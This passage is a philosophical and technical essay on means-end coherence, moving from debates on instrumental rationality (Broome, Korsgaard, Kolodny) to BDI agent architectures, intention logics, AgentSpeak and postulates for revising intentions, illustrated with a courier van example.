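Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, makes a related comparison with belief. He notes that purely formal methods of reasoning can only work once a person has given them something to work on. Someone who reasons validly but refuses to believe what good scientific evidence supports is unreasonable, though perhaps not irrational in the strictest sense. Jollimore suggests that we might well view a person who refuses to accept moral reasons the same way.

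Instrumentalists also need to claim that desires are the source of reasons. If the only truth about reasons were that they pass from ends to means, there would be nothing to pass on, and so no reasons at all. Dreier's regress argument cannot support the claim about desires, because even if it succeeds, it shows only that no one can do without the step from ends to means.

### Narrow and wide requirements

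The means/ends rule is too broad as it stands, since people want many things that they have no plan to pursue. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, points out that there is no genuine requirement to take the means to an end that one merely happens to desire. Suppose, then, that Nadia has gone beyond wanting. She intends to pass, and believes that she will pass only if she now intends to practise. Let E stand for her intention to pass, B for this belief, M for an intention to practise, and O(…) for "rationality requires that …". Philosophers have read the requirement in two ways:

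- Narrow reading: (E ∧ B) → O(M)
- Wide reading: O((E ∧ B) → M)

On the narrow reading, if Nadia has the intention to pass and the belief, she must intend to practise. On the "wide-scope" reading, which John Broome made prominent, she may instead drop either the intention or the belief. O(M) does not follow from the wide-scope requirement together with E and B, because the conditional lies inside the requirement.

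The main argument for the wide reading concerns bad ends. A ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to intend the murder. If people ought to do whatever rationality requires, he ought to intend it merely because he has adopted a bad end. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping. The wide reading avoids it because the ruler can also comply by giving up his intention to stay in power. Defenders of the narrow reading can avoid it by denying that people always ought to do what rationality requires.

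For the same reason, the wide reading is not enough to determine a plan. Nadia can have or lack each of E, B and M, which makes eight combinations. The requirement forbids only the one in which she has E and B without M. To choose among the other seven, she has to consider how much she needs a driving licence and how good her evidence is that she would otherwise fail, and the requirement covers neither.

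The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* raises a further problem for the wide reading. Suppose the ruler cannot change his intention to stay in power or his belief about his rival. Then he can comply only by intending the murder. If he ought to comply, and people ought to take the means necessary for doing what they ought to do, then he again ought to intend the murder.

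One can resist this argument by denying the principle about necessary means. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he can do so only if he accepts the commission. But he is very unlikely to write the review even if he accepts, so it may not be true that he ought to accept. Others reply that he ought both to accept and to write the review.

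The narrow reading does specify what Nadia must intend, but it would not help her. She can agree that rationality requires her to intend to practise, just as she agreed that she ought to practise, and still not form the intention.

### Whether having an end includes taking the means

Christine Korsgaard thinks it is a mistake to look for something outside Nadia's end to connect it to the means. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she complains that most philosophers accept the means-end requirement without explaining where its authority comes from. She argues that willing an end, as distinct from wishing for it, means committing oneself to bringing it about, and therefore to taking the means. Views like hers are called constitutivist because they derive the requirements on action from what it is to act or to have an end. On such a view, Nadia's friend has nothing to add, because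 Nadia is already committed to the means if she has the end. If nothing moves her towards any means at all, she only wishes that she could pass.

*Constructivism and particularism*, a chapter on the lessons of Carroll's dialogue, recounts Korsgaard's comparison of knowledge to a map. To act well, a person must be able to decide where to go and follow the map there. Someone who cannot use a map will not learn how from a second map, or from little flags marking the good routes.

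This stops the regress, but it makes failure harder to explain. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay sets two tests for any means-end norm. It must be reasonable to expect people to comply, and it must be possible for them not to. He examines interpretations by Henry Sidgwick, Jean Hampton and Korsgaard, and argues that none passes both tests. If willing to pass includes intending to practise, Nadia cannot will to pass without that intention, so there is no norm for her to break. If she can will to pass without intending to practise, then willing the end does not guarantee the step to the means.

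Some readers of Kant accept that there is no norm here. They read his statement that whoever wills the end also wills the necessary means as a description of what willing is. A constitutivist who wants to keep the norm can say that people count as having ends if they take the means often enough. Nadia could then fail once and still be an agent with ends. Kolodny and Brunero object that this does not explain what is wrong with failing once, since her status as an agent is not threatened.

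Another objection is that even a person committed to a constitutive principle needs to know how to follow it. Even if Nadia is fully committed to taking the means, she still has to recognise that she should practise this evening, when friends have invited her out. Kant anticipated Ryle's point that tips about applying tips must themselves be applied. He concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. Onora O'Neill likewise holds that principles "never determine their own applications".

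Korsgaard allows people to revise their principles when they meet an exception. *Constructivism and particularism* objects that a principle cannot guide someone who is deciding whether the present case is an exception to it, because she must judge the case before she can restate the principle to fit. Even if principles cannot guide people in such cases, they can still serve as standards for criticising what people do.

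One reply is that a rule can guide people without their reflecting on it. Esterhazy (2013), in *Reasons for Action*, defends the view that acting for a reason is rule-governed, and argues that the appearance of an infinite regress comes from a mistaken picture of how rules guide people. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Rational Powers in Action I*, treats instrumental rationality as part of an agent's rational powers, and asks which principles guide people when they use these powers. Treating instrumental rationality as a power makes sense of Nadia's failure, because people can have a power and sometimes not exercise it, but it does not explain what makes them exercise it when they do.

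Other philosophers try to derive the requirement from the beliefs that intentions involve. If intending to pass includes believing that she will pass, Nadia believes that she will pass and that she will pass only if she intends to practise. To reason consistently, she must believe that she intends to practise or give up one of the other beliefs. But she could wrongly believe that she intends to practise, and her beliefs would then fit together even though she had no such intention. Bratman also doubts that intentions always involve such beliefs. A cyclist who knows that he tends to ride home on autopilot can intend to stop at a bookshop without believing that he will stop.

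### Whether coherence gives anyone a reason

Niko Kolodny asks what reason people have to be coherent as such. A tendency to be coherent might be useful in the long run, but a reason to have a tendency is not a reason to act on it every time. Kolodny doubts even the long-run benefit, because people can become coherent by changing the wrong attitude as easily as by changing the right one. The wide requirement also covers beliefs and intentions together, yet the reasons for each seem to be of different kinds. Evidence that Nadia needs practice is a reason to believe that she does, while the value of a driving licence is a reason to intend to get one. It is hard to see what single consideration could favour a fit between the belief and the intention.

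Kolodny explains the apparent authority of coherence differently. When we call someone irrational, we point out what she already believes she has reason to do. This belief may be false, so the demand only seems to have authority. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts against this account. A woman intends to kill her boss and believes that she must poison the office coffee to do it. She knows that she ought to give up the murder, but she decides to poison the coffee. She has gone against her own judgement about her reasons, yet she still seems to have met one requirement by intending the means.

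Several philosophers have tried to supply the reason Kolodny asks for. Jonathan Way argues that incoherence wastes effort, because a person who intends an end keeps checking her progress towards it, which is pointless if she will not take the necessary means. Bratman argues that people have reason to govern themselves, and that coherence is part of doing so. Alex Worsnip argues that the incoherence of a combination of attitudes is a reason to treat it as off-limits when deliberating. Way's proposal is the easiest to apply to Nadia, who wastes her time if she thinks about the test all week and never practises. But it gives her another reason to practise or give up the test, and she already agrees that she ought to practise.

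## The view that coherence must be built into the agent's architecture

If Nadia's friend cannot get her to practise by giving her more beliefs and desires, perhaps Nadia needs something that is neither. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, drew a similar conclusion from Carroll's dialogue in a 2008 blog post, *Created Already In Motion*. He points out that a rock could not infer Y from X and X → Y, no matter how many premises it was given, because it has no process that applies modus ponens. As the post's title suggests, a mind must have some processes running from the start, because no argument can start them.

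### From belief to action

Yudkowsky then extends the point to action, using the made-up word "fuzzle" roughly where one would expect "right". Suppose a mind can apply modus ponens and has two beliefs:

- (A) If a toddler is on the train tracks, it is fuzzle to pull the toddler off.
- (B) A toddler is on the train tracks.

The mind concludes that it is fuzzle to pull the toddler off. It still does nothing unless it also has a process that sends whatever it believes to be fuzzle to its action system. One might try to supply this process as a belief:

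- (C) If the mind believes that X is fuzzle, it is fuzzle to send X to the action system.

From C, the mind can infer that it is fuzzle to send the rescue to the action system. This is one more belief about what is fuzzle, much like Nadia's belief that she ought to intend to practise. A cleverer argument might try to show the mind that it has the wrong design:

- (D) A mind that sends fuzzle plans to its action system is more fuzzle than a mind that does not.

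The mind could accept a proof of D without changing. It would change only if it already had a process that replaces its own code with code it believes to be more fuzzle.

A commenter signing as Ari objected that this only restarts the regress. Even if the mind has Yudkowsky's process, Ari wrote, it needs a second one that tells it to run the first, then a third to run the second, and so on. The reply was that "dynamics don't say things; they do things". Ari had treated the process as one more written rule, but code that is already running needs no further instruction.

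The reply defeats the objection, but it leaves open how much must be built in. Ari then compared rules of inference to machines that take axioms as input, and pointed out that some machines can be programmed through their input. Another commenter added that with a programmable mind, there is no sharp line between telling it something and physically setting a process in motion. For instance, a courier with a rule interpreter could load its rule for deleting plans from a file. Yudkowsky's argument also does not require anyone to write the process by hand, since a brain grows its processes and a language model gets its own from training. The argument therefore strongly supports the claim that something other than premises must make an agent coherent, but it gives much weaker support to any particular architecture.

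The process also needs something to trigger it at the right time. One of the commenters knew that "aqua" is Latin for water and had often seen the word "aqueduct", but had never connected the two. He suspected that people often miss inferences because they never have the relevant facts in mind together. A fixed architecture can deal with this by running the comparison on a schedule, whatever the agent is attending to.

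### The BDI loop

The best-developed architecture of this kind is the BDI agent, which has separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) give practical reasons for the third store, using the example of a system that works out when each aircraft will reach an airport and in what order the aircraft should land. The wind may shift while the system is calculating, or while the aircraft are flying to meet their assigned times. A system that followed decision theory would choose again after every change, but choosing takes time, and the wind may shift again in the meantime. A conventional program would carry out its first choice to the end, even if the wind had made it useless. Rao and Georgeff's solution is to store the current choice as the agent's intention and reconsider it only when something potentially significant happens. This assumes that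 the system can tell at once which changes are potentially significant. At the time of the paper, an air-traffic system built on these lines, called OASIS, was undergoing tests at Sydney airport.

A simple version of the loop looks like this:

```
set beliefs, goals and intentions to their starting values
repeat:
  1  news       := observe()
  2  beliefs    := revise(beliefs, news)
  3  options    := generate(plan_library, beliefs, goals)
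  4  admissible := filter(options, beliefs, intentions)
  5  intentions := intentions + choose(admissible)
  6  carry out the next step of an intention
  7  intentions := reconsider(intentions, beliefs, goals)
```

Line 3 uses the plan library. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, write each entry in the form φ[α]ψ, meaning that α is a reasonable plan for achieving ψ when the agent believes φ. The courier's library might have three entries for getting across the river:

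- bridge open [drive over the bridge] across the river
- tunnel open [drive through the tunnel] across the river
- ferry running [take the ferry] across the river

At 16:00 the courier believes that all three crossings are available. Line 3 produces three options, and line 4 keeps them all because the intention store is empty. Line 5 selects the bridge, which is the shortest. On every later pass, line 4 rejects the tunnel and the ferry because the van cannot use two crossings for one trip. The courier no longer compares routes, as it should under Bratman's theory.

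At 16:10 a message arrives that the bridge is closed. Line 2 replaces "bridge open" with "bridge closed", and line 3 now leaves only the tunnel and the ferry as options. But the plan to cross the bridge is still in the intention store, so line 4 rejects both options and line 5 adds nothing. Line 6 then drives the van a little further towards the bridge. Line 7 compares the plan with the new belief and deletes the plan, and on the next pass the courier adopts the tunnel route.

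For part of a pass, the courier intended something it believed impossible, and acted on that intention. This hardly matters if the loop runs ten times a second and the van is a mile from the river, but it matters a great deal if the next step is to drive onto the bridge. Moving line 7 to just after line 2 solves the problem. Both versions have the same stores and plans, and both would fit the description "drops plans it believes impossible", but only the revised version never acts on such a plan.

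The reconsideration step also has to distinguish a failed plan from a failed goal. *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis on how BDI agents should revise their intentions, gives the example of a Mars rover that collects rocks and puts them in a bin. If one rock turns out to be the tip of a huge boulder, the rover should give up on collecting it. If the rover's wheels slip and another rock falls into the bin by accident, it should drop the plan to deposit that rock, because the rock is already there. If a third rock falls on the ground, the plan to deposit it no longer works, but the rover should pick the rock up and try again. As with the third rock, when the bridge closes, the courier should drop its route but keep the goal of making the delivery.

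Doan (2013) writes in *Meta-APL* that most BDI languages typically have a single, hard-coded strategy for deciding which course of action to adopt. Doan's own language, Meta-APL, lets programmers write this strategy in the same language as the agent's plans, so they can change how the agent deliberates without changing the interpreter.

### Intentions as persistent goals

Around 1990, two pairs of researchers turned Bratman's theory into formal logic, to state exactly how an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions should fit together. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) presents a slightly simplified version of their definitions. If φ stands for "the parcel is at the door", then F φ means that the parcel will be at the door at some time, G φ means that it will be there from now on,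 and φ U χ means that it stays there until the statement χ is true.

- Achievement goal: AGoal φ = Pref F φ ∧ Bel ¬φ
- Persistent goal: PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ (AGoal φ U (Bel φ ∨ Bel G ¬φ))
- Intention: Intend φ = PGoal φ ∧ Bel F (some action of the agent's brings about φ)

The courier has an achievement goal if it prefers that the parcel end up at the door and believes that it is not there yet. The goal is persistent if the courier will keep it until it believes either that the parcel is there or that it never will be. The courier intends the delivery if it has this persistent goal and believes that it will achieve it through its own actions.

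Cohen and Levesque's original definition also let an agent drop a goal when some further condition ψ came true. Meyer and colleagues illustrate this with a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb the wall of his dormitory. Another student then opens the door. The first student could still climb the wall, but he no longer has a reason to. Cohen and Levesque left ψ unspecified, which makes it hard to prove anything general about agents that drop goals this way.

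Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal refers to what the agent will do later. If the courier gives up the delivery at 16:20 for no reason, then by definition it never had a persistent goal, so it never intended to deliver and has broken no rule. Korsgaard's account of willing an end has the same difficulty, since an agent that fails to take the means turns out not to have willed the end. Cohen and Levesque's definition can sort persistent agents from others, but a programmer who wants a persistent courier still has to write code that keeps the goal in place.

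Other researchers have changed the definitions. Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin consider an agent that wants a message to arrive but believes it will never find out whether it did. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, the agent has a goal it believes it will never be able to drop. Herzig and Longin replace the goal that φ be true with the goal that the agent believe φ. This solves their problem, though an agent that could choose its beliefs might then reach its goals by deceiving itself. M. D. Sadek and Philippe Bretier proposed a stronger form of commitment, under which an agent that intends an end also prefers to perform every action it believes would achieve that end. Critics replied that this could commit someone to stealing a car to get to Paris during a train strike. Ordinary means-end coherence avoids this problem because it requires an agent to intend only the means it believes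 necessary.

### Possible futures

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) followed Bratman more closely by treating intention as a separate attitude that cannot be defined in terms of belief and desire. They describe the agent's attitudes with possible worlds, each of which is a tree whose branches are the courses of action still open. If the courier does not know whether the ferry is running, it has at least two belief worlds, one with a ferry branch and one without. It believes whatever is true in all its belief worlds, has as a goal whatever is true in all its goal worlds, and intends whatever is true in all its intention worlds.

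Two conditions connect the three sets of worlds:

- For every belief world, there is a goal world that is a sub-world of it, meaning the same tree with some branches possibly removed.
- For every goal world, there is an intention world that is a sub-world of it.

For the courier, a goal world might be a belief world without the branches on which the parcel is late. An intention world might then keep only the branches that go through the tunnel.

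These conditions rule out the courier's original mistake. Suppose the courier believes that it will not cross the bridge whatever it does. Then there is no branch of any belief world on which it crosses. At least one intention world is a sub-world of a belief world, formed only by removing branches, so the courier does not cross there either. Intending to cross would require crossing in every intention world, so the courier does not intend to cross.

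Rao and Georgeff's condition on beliefs and goals is called strong realism, and there are alternatives. The 1995 paper by Rao and Georgeff lists three, which differ in what the courier may want:

| Condition | Requirement | Effect on the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Realism (Cohen and Levesque) | If the agent believes something, it also desires it | A courier that believes it will be stuck in traffic must desire to be stuck |
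| Strong realism | If the agent desires to achieve something, it believes this to be an option | A courier that is unsure whether the ferry is running cannot have the goal of taking it |
| Weak realism | If the agent desires to achieve something, it does not believe this to be impossible | A courier that is unsure about the ferry can have the goal of taking it, but must give it up on learning that the ferry is cancelled |

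Weak realism seems closest to how people plan, since they often set out for a ferry that may not be running. It also fits best with Bratman's asymmetry thesis, which holds that an agent's attitudes must be consistent with one another but need not be complete. An agent can rationally intend to take the ferry without believing that it will succeed, but it is irrational to intend this while believing that it will not take the ferry. It also need not intend everything it believes will happen. Rao and Georgeff formalized the thesis in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991). By 1995 they had found that a system meets all the usual requirements of this kind if each pair of sets of worlds merely overlaps, while systems that nest the sets inside one another meet only some of them. Later work by da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi extends the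 thesis with possibility theory, a formal theory of uncertainty.

### Side effects and means

A dentist need not intend the pain she causes. Logicians test their theories of intention on the patient's version of this case, in which the patient intends to get a filling and believes that fillings always hurt, but need not intend the pain. A simple logic that requires every intention world to be a belief world fails this test, because every intention world would then include pain, and the patient would intend it.

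Rao and Georgeff avoid this by requiring only that each belief world have a matching goal world, and each goal world a matching intention world. The agent may also have intention worlds that match none of its belief worlds. In one of these, the dentist fills the tooth and it does not hurt. The patient intends only what is true in all of her intention worlds, so this one world is enough to keep her from intending pain.

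The same freedom allows failures of means-end coherence. The courier believes that whenever it delivers by 17:00 it will have taken the tunnel, just as the patient believes that whenever she has a tooth filled she will be in pain. The two beliefs have the same logical form, so a courier can satisfy Rao and Georgeff's conditions while it intends to deliver, believes that the tunnel is necessary, and does not intend to take it. Their logic excludes plans that conflict with beliefs, but does not require the agent to adopt any means. In a BDI program, line 3 of the loop supplies the means by looking up a plan for the goal. The program treats the tunnel differently from the pain because a programmer has listed the tunnel as a way across the river but has not listed pain as a way to fill a tooth.

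This logic rules out an agent like Carroll's Tortoise. If X and X → Y are true in every belief world, then Y is too, so an agent that believes the premises automatically believes the conclusion. It also believes every logical truth, however complicated, and has every logical truth as a goal and an intention. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience, and Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their system has it. The idealisation is serious here because the logic describes how an agent's attitudes fit together once it has drawn every conclusion, whereas Carroll asked how a reasoner draws one.

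### Three degrees of commitment

The conditions on worlds apply to a single moment. For changes over time, Rao and Georgeff's first paper defines three kinds of agent, which differ in when they drop an intention:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes that achieving it is an option.
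- An open-minded agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has achieved it or no longer has it as a goal.

In symbols, where "inevitable" means on every branch, "optional" means on at least one branch, and ◇φ means that φ is true at some later time, the rule for the single-minded agent is:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)))

The other two rules differ only in the condition after U, which is BEL(φ) for blind commitment and BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) for open-minded commitment.

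When the bridge closes, the single-minded courier stops believing that it can cross and drops the plan. The open-minded courier drops it too, because under strong realism it cannot keep a goal it does not believe is an option. The open-minded courier would also drop the plan if the dispatcher cancelled the delivery. Rao and Georgeff suggest that an agent could be open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. Such a courier could give up the delivery for a more important one, but would not keep comparing the tunnel with the ferry. None of these strategies covers Bratman's harder case, in which the toll turns out to be higher than expected but the tunnel is still both an option and a goal.

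The blindly committed courier ignores the dispatcher's message and keeps its plan to cross. Since it can intend only what it believes to be an option, it must also keep believing that it can cross. This keeps it perfectly coherent. Rao and Georgeff's 1995 paper describes such an agent as one that denies any change to its beliefs that conflicts with its commitments.

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe, on every branch of the future, that it has achieved what it intends. Under one of their axioms, an agent never keeps an intention forever, and blind commitment means that it cannot drop the intention until it believes it has succeeded. If a further axiom makes all the agent's beliefs true, the agent does succeed.

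In the courier example, this means that a van that intends to cross the bridge will cross it, even though no step of the proof involves driving. If the bridge stays closed, the axioms cannot all be true of any van with that intention. Rao and Georgeff point out that the proof works whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They then prove a more useful theorem about a single-minded agent that carries out only actions it intends and does not lose its beliefs about their results. Such an agent comes to believe that it has succeeded, and it has in fact succeeded if its beliefs are true.

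### From axioms to programs

One of Rao and Georgeff's axioms corresponds closely to the process that Yudkowsky wanted between belief and action:

INTEND(does(e)) → does(e)

Under the axiom, if an agent intends to perform a single basic action now, it does so, or at least tries to, since the environment determines whether it succeeds. Meyer and colleagues think this is rather strict, because an agent might reasonably put the action off. The axiom describes the agents that satisfy it. Adding it to the courier's belief store would be like adding C to the beliefs of Yudkowsky's mind. The van moves because line 6 of the loop moves it, and the axiom is true of the courier only if line 6 works.

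For years, little connected such axioms with working programs. Rao explained in 1996 that proving theorems in the logics was too complex for practical use, so builders of BDI systems had treated beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures. Yadav and Sardina add that the logics leave out the plan library, which determines most of what a BDI agent can do. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues also point out in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) that if a theory defines mental states abstractly, nobody can check whether a real program has them.

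Rao's response was a small programming language called AgentSpeak(L), an idealised version of an existing BDI system. An AgentSpeak(L) agent has a set of beliefs and a library of plans. When it has a goal, or when its beliefs change, the interpreter looks for a plan that fits. An intention is a stack of partly completed plans. If a step of one plan is a subgoal, the interpreter puts a plan for the subgoal on top of the stack and finishes that one first. The language has an operational semantics, a set of rules that specify which states can follow any given state of the agent.

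This makes it possible to prove that a program will be coherent by examining how it runs. In *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*, Bordini and Moreira (2004) checked AgentSpeak(L) against each of nine principles that Rao and Georgeff had derived from the asymmetry thesis. To do this, they first used the states in the language's operational semantics to define what it means for an AgentSpeak(L) agent to believe, desire or intend something. In a logic of possible worlds, one can simply stipulate that intentions must be consistent with beliefs, but when beliefs and intentions are parts of a program's state, their consistency depends on the interpreter.

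Applying the method to the courier's loop, which is much simpler than AgentSpeak(L), shows how such a proof works. The courier counts as believing whatever is in its belief store and as intending to achieve the goals of the plans in its intention store. This example uses the version of the loop that reconsiders straight after revising beliefs.

The courier never carries out a step of a plan that it believes impossible. When the courier revises its beliefs, it may come to believe that some of its plans are impossible, but the next line deletes them. Lines 3 to 5 add only a plan that has passed the filter, and no line changes the beliefs again before line 6. So when the van moves, the intention store contains no plan that the courier believes impossible. This holds for every possible run, provided that `reconsider` and `filter` recognise every plan that the beliefs rule out. In the original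 order, the principle fails, as the message at 16:10 shows.

The courier can also intend to deliver the parcel without believing that it will, as a single run shows. At 16:00 the intention store contains a plan for the delivery, while the belief store contains three statements about crossings and none about whether the parcel will arrive. The courier also doesn't intend everything it believes. No line of the loop turns a belief that the tunnel charges a toll into an intention to pay tolls, so the courier has no trouble with side effects.

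Means-end coherence depends on the library, so the loop alone cannot guarantee it. If the courier believes that the tunnel is the only way to arrive on time, line 3 will find the entry for the tunnel, provided there is one. If a programmer forgot to write that entry, the courier will keep its goal and do nothing about it.

Programmers can also check a particular agent along with its plans. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues translate AgentSpeak programs into languages that existing model checkers can read, and they write the properties to be checked in a simplified BDI logic. A model checker searches the states a program can reach for one that violates a stated property. Its result holds for only one program, while a proof about the language holds for every program written in it. But model checking can cover mistakes in the plan library that a proof about the language cannot.

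Designers can be guided by principles that their interpreter does not yet satisfy. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) develops a BDI language with a kind of commitment scheme for goals, so the language itself determines what happens to a goal after a plan fails. Leask goes further and has the agent compare possible ways of carrying out its plans together, discard those it could not execute, and commit to the one it prefers. There are usually too many to compare, so the practical version examines a sample. This version commits to a rational choice only under conditions that Leask sets out.

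### What the loop depends on

The loop can only be as capable as its plan library, whether a programmer writes the plans by hand or a language model drafts them. Yadav and Sardina use a small game in which an agent must carry gold to a depot. The agent has one group of plans for moving about, one for picking up gold and one for dropping it at the depot. Without the plans for picking up gold, the agent will never win, even though nothing physically prevents it from picking gold up. Their logic can distinguish what an agent could achieve by any legal action from what it can achieve with the plans it has. A developer can use this to find out before the game that something is missing, but still has to write the missing plan.

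A plan in the library can also be wrong. Someone might write "bridge closed" instead of "bridge open" as the condition for using the bridge. The courier would then consider the bridge exactly when it was closed, and only the filter could stop it. If the filter checked for overlapping appointments but not for closed roads, the courier would adopt the plan and drive to the closed bridge, even though the loop had run as written.

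Finally, the loop compares symbols, so its guarantee does not cover what they stand for. The courier can go wrong even when a report is correct. Suppose a message reads "Crossing 4 shut until 18:00", but nobody has told the courier that crossing 4 is the bridge. `revise` stores the sentence next to "bridge open". `reconsider` searches for "bridge closed", does not find it, and leaves the plan in place, although a person reading the belief store would see the conflict.

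## The view that explicit rules and a separate checker can secure coherence

The courier's loop kept it from acting on any plan it believed impossible, as long as the functions `filter` and `reconsider` recognised every such plan. A designer who doesn't trust an agent to contain such functions can write the requirements as explicit rules and have a separate checker, outside the agent, apply them to each proposed plan. The checker rejects a route over a closed bridge whether the route came from a plan library, a language model or a human dispatcher.

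This independence is the best argument for the view. It is very hard to tell from a language model's weights whether its plans will fit its beliefs, but anyone can read a rule about closed roads, and an engineer can change it without retraining anything. Designers can also look for conflicts among the rules before the van leaves the depot. Suppose one rule forbids roads that the courier believes closed, and another sends all urgent parcels over the bridge. The courier can obey both whenever the bridge is open, so the rules are consistent. But a program that checks all four combinations of open or closed bridge and urgent or ordinary parcel will find that the courier cannot obey both when the bridge is closed and the parcel is urgent. The designer can then decide which rule takes priority.

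### What a revised set of intentions must satisfy

When the bridge closes, the courier needs a new plan as well as a reason to drop the old one. One way to specify the new plan is with postulates, which are conditions that the result of a change must satisfy, whatever algorithm makes the change. The best-known ones, the AGM postulates, concern only beliefs and are named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published their theory in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *AGM Postulates* lists eight. They require the new statement to be among the revised beliefs. If it doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent adds it, draws the consequences and keeps everything it already believed. If the old beliefs and the new statement were each consistent, the revised beliefs must be consistent too.

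These conditions settle part of the problem that Harman raised about premises. If the courier believes X and X → Y and then learns that Y is false, it must accept the new information and give up at least one of its two earlier beliefs, but the postulates don't determine which.

Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, extend this approach to desires and intentions. They assume that the agent already has an AGM method for its beliefs. It also has recipes, each of which pairs an action with the result it brings about, and its intentions are the recipes it has selected. Finally, it assigns a value to every set of desires and a cost to sets of actions. The benefit of a set of intentions is the value of the desires it would satisfy minus the cost of its actions. Five axioms define a rational state:

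- A1: The agent's beliefs are consistent.
- A2: The agent believes that it can carry out every action it intends.
- A3: The results it intends are consistent with one another.
- A4: It does not intend a result that it believes it already has.
- A5: No other set of intentions that satisfies these conditions has a greater benefit.

Grant and colleagues call a state weakly rational if it satisfies the first four. An agent with consistent beliefs and no intentions is weakly rational, so a courier could meet this standard by staying in the depot. Only A5 requires it to deliver anything. A5 also enforces much of means-end coherence. For example, it rules out paying for a flight without planning how to reach the airport, because the agent would get nothing for its money. The wide reading of the means-end requirement left Nadia free to practise parking or to give up her driving test. Under A5, her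 choice would depend on how the value of passing compares with the effort of practising.

When the agent learns something, the postulates require it to revise its beliefs by the AGM method, keep its desires, values and costs unchanged, and end in a rational state. If several sets of intentions are equally good, it must choose one that keeps as many of its old intentions as possible. If several sets still tie, it must choose one with the fewest intentions.

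### A cancelled flight, step by step

Grant and colleagues' main example is a traveller in Paris who wants to be in London, to have a good meal and to stop being hungry. Being in London is worth 1,000 to him, and all three together are worth 1,100. The flight costs 500. A taxi would get him to the airport early enough to eat well there, and the taxi and meal together cost 90. He intends to take the taxi, eat at the airport and fly, for a benefit of 1,100 − 590 = 510. If he took the bus and bought a takeaway instead, he would spend 50 less but miss the good meal, and the benefit would be 1,035 − 540 = 495.

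Bad weather then makes the flight impossible:

1. The traveller gives up his belief that he can fly to London. He still wants to go there.
2. His intention to fly now violates A2, so he cannot keep his old set of intentions.
3. He could drop the flight and keep the rest. This satisfies the first four axioms, but the taxi and the meal cost 90, and a good meal that relieves his hunger is worth only 70. The benefit is −20, and he would do better to intend nothing, so A5 excludes this set.
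4. Eating at home and buying a takeaway each cost 20 and relieve his hunger, which is worth 35. Both have a benefit of 15, and no other set does better.
5. Neither option keeps any of his old intentions, and each consists of one intention, so the rule about staying close to the old set does not separate them. He may choose either, and Grant and colleagues have him eat at home.

A program with only the rule "delete any intention that has become impossible" would have stopped at step 3. The traveller would still take a taxi to the airport as part of his plan to have lunch, even though he could not fly from there.

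The postulates are less successful at keeping plans stable, because the agent considers its old intentions only after it has maximised benefit. Suppose the flight is running, and the traveller's colleague promises him dinner at a fine restaurant in London. His plan is still possible and still worth 510. But he no longer needs the airport meal, so he switches to the bus and a takeaway, which raises the benefit to 560. Switching may be sensible for a gain of 50, but under the postulates he would also switch for a gain of one. Bratman's agent would not reopen a settled plan each time it learned of a slightly better one. Grant and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and place their model between Bratman's kind of commitment and a decision theory that recalculates the best action at every step. Van Zee's (2020) approach seems closer to Bratman's, since an agent is committed to its intended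 actions as long as its database of beliefs and intentions is coherent.

Grant and colleagues also let someone else give the agent an intention, which can change the agent's beliefs. If the traveller's wife asks him to buy their son a present at the airport, he comes to believe that he can buy one there and gives up any belief that he already has one. The justification is that the person giving the instruction may know more than he does. The same postulate would let a dispatcher order the courier over the closed bridge. The courier would then have to believe that it could cross, and its new state would satisfy all five axioms.

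### Plans that get in each other's way

To keep their model simple, Grant and colleagues set aside cases in which one intended action affects whether another is possible. A courier van meets such cases every day. Suppose it intends to charge its battery and to deliver a parcel across the river. Charging requires driving to the depot and plugging in, and delivery requires taking the ferry and handing over the parcel. Each plan works by itself. The four steps can be interleaved in six ways that keep each plan's steps in order. In five of them, the van boards the ferry before it has charged, which leaves it across the river from the depot unless it plans a return trip.

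GROVE, Leask's model of intention revision, chooses among these combined sequences, which it derives from a tree of goals, plans and subgoals. It removes those that the agent could not execute, so in the courier's case only the sequence in which the courier charges first would remain. If the ferry then stopped running, GROVE would remove that sequence too and have to build new ones from another plan in the library, such as taking the tunnel. It uses preferences only to rank the sequences that the agent can execute, so a strong preference for the ferry could not keep a plan to take it from being removed.

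Leask uses the Mars rover again to illustrate the role of preferences. On its way to collect several rocks, the rover detects an interesting new one. It has to work out whether it can reach the new rock and whether all the rocks will fit in its container. If they won't fit, it should collect the combination it prefers, even if that means abandoning a rock it has already made progress towards. Leask also shows that GROVE is weakly rational in Grant and colleagues' sense.

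The number of sequences grows very quickly. Two plans of five steps each can be interleaved in 252 ways, and three such plans in 756,756, so the practical version of GROVE examines a sample. Sampling works well when good sequences are common. If one sequence in a hundred is good enough, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, however many sequences there are. If only one of the 756,756 works, the same sample will almost certainly miss it.

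### Choosing the most coherent set

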